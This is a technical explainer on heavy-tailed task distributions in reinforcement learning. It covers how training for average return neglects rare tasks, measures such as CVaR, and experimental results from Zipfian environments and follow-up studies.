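# Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions in Reinforcement Learning: How Rare, Low-Return Tasks Are Neglected and How to Detect Them

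## Tasks, returns and heavy-tailed distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers often train one agent on a family of environments. For example, they may train a robot arm with different loads, a driving program in different weather, or a language model on different prompts. Each version of the environment is a task, and the task distribution gives the probability of each task.

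In a heavy-tailed task distribution, each unusual task is improbable, but together the unusual tasks make up a noticeable share of what the agent will meet. Training normally aims to maximize average reward, and an agent can achieve a high average while doing badly on the unusual tasks. Researchers disagree about how to find the tasks that an agent handles badly but could handle better. Some look for low reward and some for rarity, while others estimate the room for improvement or train a separate model to predict failure. This disagreement is hard to follow without definitions, because "rare", "risky" and "heavy-tailed" mean different things in related fields.

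### One environment, many tasks

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function r and a distribution p₀ over starting states. A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it assigns a probability to each action. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it, usually with later rewards discounted:

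G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its undiscounted value.

*Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2023) provides a small example that we will use throughout. An agent controls a point mass, a dot that it pushes with forces along two axes. The dot has to go through a door in a wall to reach a goal on the far side. The episode ends when the dot hits the wall or reaches the goal. The task is the door's position c, which can be anywhere from −7 to 7. The possible states and actions are the same for every c, but the effects of the actions differ, since a push that carries the dot through the door at one value of c drives it into the wall at another.

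*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gave this arrangement its formal name. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts C, shared state and action spaces, and a function that maps each context c to an ordinary MDP with its own transitions pᶜ, rewards rᶜ and starting distribution p₀ᶜ. The context stays fixed for the whole episode, as a patient's age and gender do while a doctor tracks blood sugar. Defining separate transition probabilities for each context is more compact than including the context in the state. The enlarged state space would split into disconnected parts, because the agent can never move between states with different contexts.

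Later authors kept the structure but changed what the agent knows. Hallak and colleagues mostly study hidden contexts and assume no probability distribution over them, so the environment may pick the next context at random, adversarially or in any other way. In Koprulu and colleagues' version, the policy sees the context, and tasks come from a fixed target distribution φ. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) studies meta-reinforcement learning, where tasks also come from a distribution but the agent has to infer the current task from its experience so far. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) still defines a context as the parameters that fix dynamics and reward, and a task as the environment that a context specifies.

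Write V(c) for the expected return of a policy on task c. Average-return training then looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[V(c)], with c drawn from φ.

Everything that follows depends on the shape of φ and on how V(c) varies across it.

### Heavy and light tails

Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, warn that five people from different communities are likely to give five different definitions of a heavy-tailed distribution. Their own takes the exponential distribution as the yardstick. Let T(x) be the probability that a random quantity X exceeds x. The distribution of X has a heavy right tail if, for every λ > 0,

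lim sup T(x) / e^(−λx) = ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability T(x), divided by any decaying exponential, however slow, reaches arbitrarily large values as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The same test applied to −X covers the left tail. An equivalent test, often easier to use, is whether the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is e^(μs + σ²s²/2), which is finite, so the normal is light-tailed. The exponential distribution is also light-tailed, but sits on the boundary. The Pareto distribution, in which T(x) falls as a power of x, is heavy-tailed because any growing exponential eventually exceeds any power of x.

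The Cauchy distribution makes the contrast visible because its density looks at first glance like a normal bell curve. With centre l and scale s, the density is

f(x) = 1 / (πs[1 + ((x − l)/s)²]).

The distribution's tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, so we describe it by its median and by s, the median distance from that median. When k is large, the probability of a value more than k times s above the median is roughly 1/(πk), so doubling the distance only halves the probability.

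Koprulu and colleagues define both distributions over the door position, with centre 3.5 and scale 0.7. The comparison below does not account for the walls of the room.

| Distance of the door from 3.5 | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 scale unit (0.7) | 31.7% | 50% |
| More than 3 scale units (2.1) | 0.27% | 20.5% |
| More than 5 scale units (3.5) | 0.00006% | 12.6% |
| More than 10 scale units (7) | below 10⁻²⁰% | 6.3% |

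About 99.7% of normal draws fall within three scale units of the centre. For the Cauchy, the share is (2/π)·arctan 3, or about 79.5%. Koprulu and colleagues report 99.617% and 35.0828%. Their normal figure is close to the exact one, but their Cauchy figure is far too low and so greatly overstates the contrast. Their argument still holds with the correct figures, because about one door in five lies outside the interval under the Cauchy, compared with about one in 370 under the normal.

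Part of the remaining gap arises because the two distributions' scales measure different things. The normal's scale is its standard deviation, which the Cauchy doesn't have. If we widen the normal until half of its draws also lie within 0.7 of the centre, about 4.3% of them fall more than 2.1 away. The Cauchy's share is still about five times as large, and this ratio grows quickly with distance.

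A further difficulty with calling this example heavy-tailed is that the room limits where the door can be. No door can stand beyond 7, so T(x) is zero from there on, and the average of e^(sX) can never exceed e^(7s). By the formal test, no distribution on [−7, 7] has a heavy tail. The same is true of distributions over a robot's mass, a planet's gravity or any other parameter with a largest and a smallest possible value. Koprulu and colleagues fit the Cauchy distribution into the room by clipping, which moves every draw outside the range to the nearest border. This puts about 6.3% of draws exactly at 7 and 2.1% exactly at −7. Under the normal distribution, about three draws in ten million reach the right border and almost none reach the left.

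Clipping makes the door at 7, previously one of many improbable distant positions, the most probable single position in the room. Before clipping, the 8.4% now at the two borders was spread over positions that were each improbable. For a bounded task space, the relevant quantity is the total probability of tasks that are individually rare. When researchers in this field call a task distribution heavy-tailed, they usually mean that this total is too large to ignore, whether or not the formal limit exists.

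### Skew and tail weight

Many tasks have no natural position on a line. Prompts, objects and game levels form a list, and the usual model for an uneven list is a power law. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, collects examples that run from the words of *Moby Dick* to moon craters and the populations of US cities, the largest of which has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest. Zipf's law, in its general form, ranks the items from most to least common and gives the item of rank k the probability

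p(k) = k^(−a) / Z,

where Z is the sum of k^(−a) over all ranks, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent a sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. For words it is close to 1.

In *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) used this formula to build training environments and tested agents separately on the rarest fifth of each list. Two of their settings show the difference between an uneven distribution and a heavy-tailed one.

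| | a = 1, 30 tasks | a = 3, 50 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most common item | 25% | 83% |
| Most common item relative to the rarest | 30 times | 125,000 times |
| Joint probability of the rarest fifth | 5.5% (six tasks) | 0.009% (ten objects) |

With a = 1 the skew is moderate and the tail has real weight. In a million draws the rarest task comes up more than 8,000 times. With a = 3 the skew is enormous and the tail weighs almost nothing: the ten rarest objects together come up about 90 times in a million draws, and the rarest about seven times. (These are single draws. An episode in that environment involves three different objects, which raises the chance of seeing a rare one, though it stays well under 1%.)

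Chan and colleagues write that a higher exponent should make rare situations harder to learn. The counts support this, since an agent can hardly learn from seven examples what it learns from thousands. A higher exponent also reduces what the agent loses by not learning them. If the training distribution matches what the agent will encounter in use, total failure on the ten rarest objects would affect only about one draw in 11,000, so one needs another reason to care about it. Rare cases may matter more than common ones. For example, a self-driving car sees people in the road less often than lane markers, but failing to recognize a person is worse. The agent may also face a different distribution after training. With a = 1, failure on the six rarest tasks would affect one draw in eighteen, which is enough to matter without either of these reasons.

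Some of the confusion over terms arises because a power law describes two distributions: the ranks of tasks drawn at random according to their frequency, and the frequencies of the tasks on the list. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) links the two in its appendix. If the share of items with frequency f falls as f^(−β), then frequency falls with rank as a power with exponent a = 1/(β − 1). For example, a = 1 corresponds to β = 2, and a = 3 to β = 4/3. Raising a therefore makes the tail of the frequencies heavier, as a few tasks become overwhelmingly common. It also makes the tail of the ranks lighter, because the rare tasks together make up a smaller share of draws. Two authors can thus both call a distribution "more heavy-tailed" and mean opposite changes. The distribution of ranks is the one that matters for the neglect of rare tasks.

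### Rare tasks and risky tasks

A rare task has low probability under φ, or low density on a continuous scale such as the door position, where any exact value has probability zero. A risky task is one on which the current policy does badly compared with other tasks. Greenberg and colleagues define this precisely by fixing a tail fraction α, say 0.1, and finding the α-quantile of V(c), the value below which the worst 10% of tasks lie, weighted by probability. The tasks with V(c) at or below that value form the α-tail. Because V(c) depends on the policy, a task can enter or leave the α-tail during training, while its rarity depends only on φ and stays the same.

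The point-mass room contains examples of every combination. Koprulu and colleagues describe a door in the middle of the room as an easy task, the one with the highest return under an optimal policy. When φ is centred at 3.5, a door at 0 is five scale units from the centre and its Cauchy density is one twenty-sixth of the peak, so this easy task is rare. The normal version has tasks that are both common and risky, if we assume that the best achievable return falls steadily as the door moves away from the middle. The worst 20% of tasks then begins at about 4.09, less than one scale unit from the centre, where the density is still 70% of its maximum. Koprulu and colleagues' plot of this case also shows the risky doors close to the mean, on its right side. They define risky tasks slightly more strictly than Greenberg and colleagues, counting a task as risky only when its return falls below the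 mean of the worst α fraction.

Koprulu and colleagues nevertheless report that rarity and risk are correlated across tasks, and in their Cauchy version the risky doors are concentrated at the borders. This correlation depends on the room as well as on heavy tails, because the doors far from the centre of the distribution are also the hard ones. If the distribution were centred on one of the borders instead, the easiest doors would be among the rare ones.

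Evidence from image recognition also counts against treating rarity and risk as the same thing. *TARS* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to image recognition in specialised domains, where some classes have very few examples. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the model's error rate did not rise steadily as classes became rarer. The method therefore scores each class by the product of rarity and error, so a class gets the most extra weight when it is both rare and badly recognised. Image classes are not control tasks, and the correlation between rarity and risk could be strong in one domain and weak in another. But the result makes it hard to assume that a method that looks for rare tasks will find the risky ones, or the reverse.

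### Heavy-tailed rewards are a different problem

A search for "heavy-tailed reinforcement learning" mostly turns up work on heavy-tailed rewards. In this work, the agent faces a single environment whose noisy rewards take extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would produce, as happens with asset prices or network delays. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, assume only that rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + ε for some ε between 0 and 1, which permits infinite variance. An ordinary sample average is then too unreliable for the usual guarantees, so they use more robust estimates, for instance by setting very large observations to zero, or by splitting the sample into blocks and taking the median of the block averages.

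Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate the return that will follow from each state, can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) ran it on a random process with 64 states and Pareto noise of infinite variance, and its error failed to vanish and sometimes grew. A modified version that skips any update larger than a slowly rising threshold did converge.

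This literature also uses "heavy-tailed" more narrowly. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) applies the term only to distributions that have only a finite moment of order 1 + ε. The log-normal distribution's tail is heavier than any exponential distribution's, but it would not qualify because all its moments are finite. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is a recent paper on the topic.

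Heavy-tailed rewards and heavy-tailed tasks can occur separately. The point-mass agent could receive light-tailed rewards at every door while the doors follow a clipped Cauchy distribution, and a single fixed door could give Pareto-distributed rewards. The two problems also need opposite remedies. The algorithm should damp the influence of extreme rewards because they are largely noise, but damping the influence of extreme tasks would make the agent neglect real environments it may have to face.

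### Measuring the worst cases

The average J(π) is a poor measure of performance in the tail, so work on robustness needs a second measure. The most common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), long established in finance. CVaR at tail fraction α is the mean return over the worst α fraction of cases. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the single worst outcome.

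For continuous returns one can write this as the average of X given that X lies at or below its α-quantile. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the formula breaks when returns take separate values, because a whole block of probability can sit exactly at the quantile. Their general definition counts only as much of that block as is necessary to fill up α. With v for the quantile,

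CVaR = (1/α) · [P(X < v) · E(X | X < v) + (α − P(X < v)) · v].

Suppose there are two tasks, A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05. Policy 1 has a return of 10 on A and −20 on B. Policy 2 has a return of 8.5 on A and 2 on B. Their mean returns are 8.5 and 8.175, so training that maximizes average return selects policy 1.

When α = 0.1, task B makes up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, and task A makes up the other half. The average return over this tail is (0.05 × (−20) + 0.05 × 10)/0.1 = −5 for policy 1 and (0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 8.5)/0.1 = 5.25 for policy 2. The simple formula would give 8.5 for policy 1 instead of −5, because the policy's 10% quantile is 10 and every outcome is at or below 10, so the formula would average over all outcomes and give the overall mean.

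| Tail fraction α | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 8.5 | 8.175 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.85 |
| 0.1 | −5 | 5.25 |
| 0.05 | −20 | 2 |

Policy 2 comes out ahead at every α below about 0.78, so the preference for it does not depend on a precise choice of threshold. The quantile alone, which finance calls value at risk, would have missed the loss on B. At 10%, the quantile is 10 for policy 1 and 8.5 for policy 2, and neither value would change if the return on B were −2,000.

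A second formula, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) states for losses, avoids the problem with the block of probability. Rewritten for returns, CVaR is the largest value of t − E[max(t − X, 0)]/α over all numbers t. For policy 1, the best choice is t = 10, which again gives 10 − (0.05 × 30)/0.1 = −5. The formula holds for any distribution, and it suits learning algorithms because they can adjust t along with the policy.

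Whether policy 2 is better depends on who bears the result. An operator who runs the agent thousands of times, keeps the total return and can tolerate an occasional −20 should choose policy 1, which returns 0.325 more per run on average. Someone who needs a dependable result on whichever task comes up, and cannot know beforehand which it will be, has reason to prefer policy 2, which returns 1.5 less on task A but 22 more on task B. Greenberg and colleagues make a similar argument about commercial products. If 10% of clients report poor performance, others may avoid the product however good its average performance is. They also explain why maximising the minimum return is not always a suitable alternative. In some problems, such as certain medical treatments, the worst outcome is unavoidable, so a criterion based only on that outcome cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

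They apply CVaR to V(c), the expected return on each task, which is the natural choice when the concern is neglected tasks. Koprulu and colleagues apply it to the returns of individual episodes instead. The results differ when returns vary widely by chance within a task, because an unlucky episode on an easy task then also falls in the tail.

An agent that earned 10 on A and 2 on B would beat both policies in the example, with a mean of 9.6 and a worst-10% mean of 6. If the policy can see which task it faces, and nothing limits what it can represent or how long it can practise, then maximising the average means doing as well as possible on every task with nonzero probability, which also maximises the CVaR. The two objectives conflict only when the agent has to trade performance on one task for performance on another. The agent may be unable to tell A from B in time, like a driver who must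 go slowly on every road because some are icy. Or the tasks may have to share a network of limited size or a limited number of training episodes.

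## How training on average return neglects rare tasks

When training episodes are limited and all tasks share one network, optimizing average return can leave an agent bad at rare tasks. The agent seldom encounters any given rare task, and those few episodes barely affect its updates. Skills learned on common tasks may not transfer to rare ones. Someone who monitors only the average return can easily miss the resulting failures.

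### Too few encounters

A typical algorithm collects a batch of episodes, updates the policy and repeats. Suppose each batch holds 64 episodes, with tasks drawn from φ. A task of probability 0.001 is absent from a batch with probability 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94%, so it appears in roughly one batch in sixteen. If a hundred tasks each have this probability, together they make up 10% of φ, and the average batch contains about six episodes from the group. After 1,000 batches, the agent has practised each of them only about 64 times, compared with about 16,000 times for a task of probability 0.25.

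These counts understate the problem when rewards are sparse, because an episode without a reward often gives the algorithm little to learn from. If the agent succeeds on the rare task once in fifty attempts, it earns a reward on that task about once every 50,000 episodes, or every 780 batches. Koprulu and colleagues add that risky tasks need more samples than others because good behaviour on them is harder to find.

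Some tasks may never come up in training at all. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study their total probability, the unseen mass. A task of probability p fails to appear in n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails to appear, it adds p to the unseen mass, and otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore p(1 − p)ⁿ, and summing over all tasks gives

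E[Uₙ] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

This is also the probability that the next task drawn is one the agent has never seen. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives the same sum as the error rate of a simple learner that memorises the answer to every item it sees and fails on every new one.

The tail of the task distribution determines how fast the sum falls. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so a task with p much larger than 1/n has almost certainly appeared, and one with p much smaller than 1/n almost certainly has not. The unseen mass is therefore roughly the total probability of the tasks with p below 1/n.

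Take an endless list of tasks with power-law probabilities p(k) = Ck^(−a), where a > 1. The probability drops to 1/n at rank K = (Cn)^(1/a). Replacing the sum beyond K with an integral gives

C·K^(1−a) / (a − 1) = [C^(1/a) / (a − 1)] · n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

Replacing the sharp boundary at K with the factor e^(−np) changes the constant but not the power of n. Hutter writes the exponent as α + 1 and gets the same result, n^(−α/(1+α)).

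For a geometric tail, each task is r times as likely as the one before it, so p(k) = (1 − r)r^(k−1). The tasks beyond rank K have a total probability of r^K, which equals p(K)·r/(1 − r). When p(K) = 1/n, this total is r/[(1 − r)n], so the unseen mass falls roughly as 1/n. The table uses more exact constants.

| Number of draws | Geometric, r = 1/2 | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
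| 100 | 1.4% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.014% | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014% | 0.069% | 0.94% |

Halving the unseen mass takes twice as many draws under the geometric distribution, four times as many under the power law with a = 2, eight times as many with a = 1.5, and 2,048 times as many with a = 1.1.

A real list of tasks is finite, so the power law holds only until almost every task has appeared in the sample. After that, the unseen mass falls exponentially. Reaching that point can take a large sample. In the first 20,469 words of a book that Hutter used as a test case, more than half of the distinct words appeared only once.

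The formula is too optimistic for reinforcement learning in one respect, because it counts a task as learned after a single encounter. With a = 2 and a million draws, the tasks that the agent has never met carry 0.07% of the probability. The tasks that it can expect to have met fewer than a thousand times carry about 2.5%. The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that practice on one task never helps with another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) starts from Hutter's formula and then considers data built from nested rules, where performance depends on how many of the rules the learner can infer from its examples. (Estimating the unseen mass when nobody knows the probabilities is a separate problem, which comes later.)

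### Little weight in a shared network

A rare task also has little influence on the direction of learning. Since J is the sum of p(c)V(c) over tasks, its gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises J fastest, is

∇J = Σ p(c)∇V(c).

Training on average return weights each task's gradient by the task's probability. If every task had its own parameters, a low probability would only slow learning on that task. In a shared network, a step that improves common tasks can also make the agent worse at a rare one.

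Consider one rare task of probability p and one common task of probability 1 − p, whose gradients have equal length. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that ρ = 1 when they point the same way and ρ = −1 when they are opposed. A small step along ∇J changes the return on the rare task in proportion to

p + (1 − p)ρ.

This is never negative at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.001 it is negative whenever ρ is below about −0.001, so almost any conflict between the tasks makes the agent worse at the rare one.

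The conflict should ease once the agent has mastered the common task, because the gradient of a mastered task is close to zero. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) gives a reason why the rare task may still recover slowly. The paper analyses a problem with two contexts and two actions, where the reward is 1 if the action matches the context and 0 otherwise. The contexts share one parameter, which makes ρ = −1/2. When the agent learns from its own attempts, the gradient for a context with success rate u is proportional to u(1 − u), because an agent that rarely picks the right action rarely receives a reward. In supervised learning, a label supplies the right action whatever the learner would have chosen, so the gradient is proportional to 1 − u. At a success rate of 1%, the supervised factor is a hundred times as large.

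From a poor start, the agent often improves on one context while getting worse at the other. It then has to learn the second context from a very low success rate, so performance stays flat for a long time. These plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each context its own network, used supervised learning, or had the agent explore uniformly at random. They weighted the contexts equally, but with unequal weights, the rare task's small p would multiply its small u(1 − u), and the common task would usually be learned first. At ρ = −1/2 and equal gradient lengths, the rare task gets worse whenever p is below one third.

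Gradients differ in length between tasks, so a task's weight in training depends on more than its probability. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to language models on several kinds of problem, sampling each kind equally often. In a mix of three mathematical datasets, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others, even though arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. In a second, more varied mix, programming problems had the largest gradients and some of the smallest gains. Sampling in proportion to gradient length did not help overall. For the largest model, average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the varied mix and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematical one.

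A rare task's influence on training could therefore be larger than its probability suggests if its gradients are large, and smaller if they are small. Sampling tasks equally would not fully remove these differences. Gradient size is also not a reliable measure of how much training a task needs, because the gradient also vanishes when the agent almost never succeeds. This problem matters for hard prompts in language-model training.

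### Distance from the common tasks

An agent can do well on a task it has never practised if the task resembles ones it has. The point-mass agent doesn't need separate practice at every door position, because nearly the same pushes work for a door at 3.5 and a door at 3.6. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that trains a policy on one value of a parameter, tests it on others without further training, and uses the drop in performance to choose which task to train on next.

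Koprulu and colleagues argue that this loss grows as tasks get further apart, and that it matters more with heavy tails because more doors are then far from the ones the agent practises on most. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) extends the range of tasks an agent can handle by approximating how the dynamics and rewards change around a training task, then generating artificial experience for neighbouring tasks. The approximation is linear, so it suits environments that change smoothly with their parameters, and it probably becomes less accurate further from the training task.

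A rare task that closely resembles a common one gets most of its training from the common task's episodes, so counting only its own episodes overstates how neglected it is. Neglect is worst when a whole family of similar tasks is rare, because no task in the family gets enough practice to help the others.

### Failures hidden in the average

Suppose an agent fails only on tasks with a combined probability of 0.0001. An evaluation of 1,000 episodes drawn from the training distribution will probably include none of them. Developers often use the same evaluation to choose the learning rate, network and stopping point, so they may also tune the agent without any information about these tasks.

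When the task distribution has a heavy tail, the average shows that the agent is failing on some tasks but not which ones. If the agent fails on a hundred tasks of probability 0.001 each and succeeds on all others, its average success rate is 90%. An evaluation of 1,000 episodes contains about one attempt at each failed task, which is too few to tell a systematic failure from bad luck. Evaluating rare tasks separately would solve this, but it requires knowing which tasks are rare.

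### The first test with deep networks

Chan and colleagues were the first to directly test deep reinforcement learning on task distributions deliberately skewed to follow a power law. In each of three environments, they ran one test of the trained agents with all situations appearing equally often and another with only the rarest 20%.

The first environment, Zipf's Playroom, is a simulated 3D room with 50 possible objects. In the lifting task, the room contains three objects and the agent receives a written instruction to lift one. Object frequencies follow a power law with exponent 3. In the putting task, the exponent is 2, and the agent must also place the object in the right one of two containers. The agent practises putting only with the ten most common objects. For the other forty, it must combine what it learned about lifting them with what it learned about putting, so a low score on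 rare objects partly reflects a failure to combine skills.

Zipf's Gridworld is a 2D maze game with 20 maps and 20 objects on each. The agent sees a picture of the target object and must reach it without touching any other. The frequencies of maps and targets each follow a power law with exponent 2. The rarest fifth of each gives 4 maps with 4 targets, and these 16 combinations together make up about one training episode in 18,000. Because each map's layout never changes, the agent can succeed by memorising a route to each target, and practice on one map may not help much on another. An agent that learns this way is close to Hutter's memorising learner.

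Zipf's Labyrinth consists of 30 existing 3D tasks, such as navigation, laser tag and memory tests, sampled from a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. Chan and colleagues ranked the tasks by frequency in their original order, which groups similar tasks together, so whole families of tasks are common or rare. They also trained agents with the order reversed.

They compared three algorithms. IMPALA and V-MPO adjust the policy directly by following a gradient, while R2D2 estimates the return of each possible action and learns from a store of past experience. The table gives success rates, except for the Labyrinth, where a score of 1 is human-level performance. The last column gives the success rate of an agent that picks objects and containers at random.

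| Setting and agent | Training distribution | All equally often | Rarest 20% | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, IMPALA | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Lifting, V-MPO | 0.970 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Lifting, R2D2 | 1.000 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Putting, IMPALA | 0.987 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Putting, R2D2 | 0.977 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Gridworld, IMPALA | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
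| Gridworld, R2D2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Labyrinth, IMPALA | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 | – |
| Labyrinth reversed, IMPALA | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 | – |

V-MPO never learned the putting task, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may not have found good settings for it.

In the lifting task, IMPALA looks almost perfect in training but succeeds on only 59% of attempts with rare objects, less than two fifths of the way from chance (33%) to a perfect score. The rarest object comes up about seven times in a million draws, so the agent has almost certainly encountered every object. It fails because it gets little practice with rare objects and they count for little in the average return, not because it has never seen them.

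The mix of objects in each episode may also widen the gap. During training, a rare object nearly always shares the room with two common ones, so an agent that knows the common names can find it by elimination. In the rare-item test, all three objects are rare, so elimination no longer works. Chan and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why training scores are so close to 1.

The clearest evidence comes from the gridworld, where IMPALA scores 0.85 in training but 0.24 on the rare combinations. Its score is still 0.69 when all situations are sampled equally often, so the failure on rare combinations is hard to detect even from that average.

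The Labyrinth results are harder to interpret. Agents score higher on the training distribution than when all tasks are sampled equally often, but they do no worse on the six rarest tasks than on the average task. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the results tables include no agent trained on all tasks equally often, so we can't tell how much of a low score is due to rarity. The reversed order allows a rough check. The six tasks that are rarest in the reversed order make up 61% of training in the original order, where the overall training score was 0.55. When those six tasks were rare, agents scored 0.35 on them. This suggests that rarity hurt performance, though the 0.55 also includes the other 24 tasks.

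### Attempts to repair the agents

Chan and colleagues tested three ways to improve performance on rare situations without changing the task distribution. One was prioritised experience replay, which R2D2 uses by default. It stores past experience and more often replays the steps where the agent's prediction of future reward was furthest off. Rare tasks should produce large errors and so be replayed more. Without prioritisation, R2D2's score in the putting task fell from 0.44 to 0.36 on rare items and from 0.61 to 0.51 on all items. The relative loss is about the same, so prioritisation helped the agent generally rather than on rare items in particular. Strengthening the prioritisation had little effect, and IMPALA, which doesn't use it, still scored higher on rare items, at 0.49.

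They also added self-supervised losses to IMPALA, which train the network to predict its own observations alongside the reward, so that an agent might learn to recognise rare objects without a reward for each one. In a third set of tests, they replaced IMPALA's memory, a recurrent network called an LSTM, with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The table shows scores on the rarest 20%.

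| Version of IMPALA | Lifting | Putting | Gridworld | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (LSTM memory) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Reconstructing images | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Reconstructing images and text | 0.66 | 0.58 | – | 0.34 |
| Predicting internal representations | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Transformer memory | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Reconstruction gave the most consistent gains, but they were modest. In lifting, reconstructing both images and text improved the score on rare items by 12% in relative terms and left the score on all items almost unchanged, so the benefit went to rare items. In the gridworld, image reconstruction raised the score on rare combinations by 20% and on all combinations by 16%. Predicting internal representations mostly hurt performance. Chan and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not adapted the method to these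 environments.

The transformer results show that an evaluation can mislead even when it samples all tasks equally often. In the gridworld, the transformer agent scored 0.82 on this evaluation and the standard agent scored 0.69, but the transformer agent did slightly worse on rare combinations. An agent without recurrent memory scored 0.77 on the same evaluation but only 0.13 on rare combinations.

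Chan and colleagues ran each condition only three times and report the median run. They caution against reading much into differences between agents, and the gridworld gain from image reconstruction (0.24 to 0.29) is within the spread of the runs. But in both the Playroom and the gridworld, the gap between training and rare-item scores is far larger than this spread.

### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

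The analysis by Schaul and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning should neglect rare tasks more than supervised learning does. Chan and colleagues expected the same and tested it with a simpler Playroom task, in which the agent starts in front of two objects and must walk to the one named. They trained an IMPALA agent on this task. Separately, they trained a classifier with the same visual and language networks, giving it the first image and the correct answer, left or right.

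The agent and the classifier both scored 1.00 on the training distribution. When all objects were equally common, the agent scored 0.78 and the classifier 0.79. On rare objects, the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64, where guessing gives about 0.5. Chan and colleagues suggest that the agent makes up for its more uneven experience by seeing each object from many distances and angles as it moves.

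The result is consistent with Schaul and colleagues' analysis, because this task avoids the near-zero u that causes the trouble. Once the agent has learned to walk up to an object, it succeeds half the time even with a name it has never learned, so u(1 − u) is near its maximum. A rare task that needs a long sequence of correct actions would start with u close to zero. The near-tie shows that skewed data can cause the neglect even when exploration plays no part, and that results from supervised learning on uneven data are relevant here.

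### Later tests

Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) ran the closest follow-up, *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*. The original training code was not public, and they could not reproduce the exact gridworld results with their own version of IMPALA, so they used a smaller gridworld, with 10 maps and 10 objects, and a shorter training run. IMPALA scored 88.3% on the training distribution, 41.1% on all combinations and 0.0% on the rarest. In a Labyrinth cut to six tasks, the corresponding scores were 63.3%, 27.9% and 5.0%. Unlike in the original Labyrinth, IMPALA scored well below its average on the rare tasks in this six-task version.

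The gridworld's rare set contains only four combinations, made from two objects and two maps. Since the layouts are fixed, the agent usually either knows a route or doesn't, and scores cluster around 0%, 25% and 50%. The follow-up's method, which stores rare experiences in a separate memory, reached 25.2%, about what an agent would score if it had learned one of the four. The follow-up confirms that agents neglect rare tasks, but its rare-case percentages are too coarse for fine comparisons between methods.

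*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) used Chan and colleagues' gridworld to study a learner that chooses among policies trained at different exponents. It gives lower bounds on the learner's losses when the true exponent differs from the one assumed. The trade-off is harsher when the learner has fewer policies to choose from.

Chan and colleagues' tables don't include a comparison with even training, but a robotics study does. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to imitate demonstrations of ten tasks in simulation. One version had 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task, while the other had 46 of the most common task and only 5 of the rarest. Average success on the seven rarer tasks fell from 43% with even data to 15% with uneven data, and two of the seven fell to zero. Average success on the three common tasks also fell,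 from 74% to 54%. Success on the most common task fell from 79% to 57%, although it had the same number of demonstrations in both versions. The uneven dataset is only about a third the size of the even one, so part of the drop in success comes from having less data overall.

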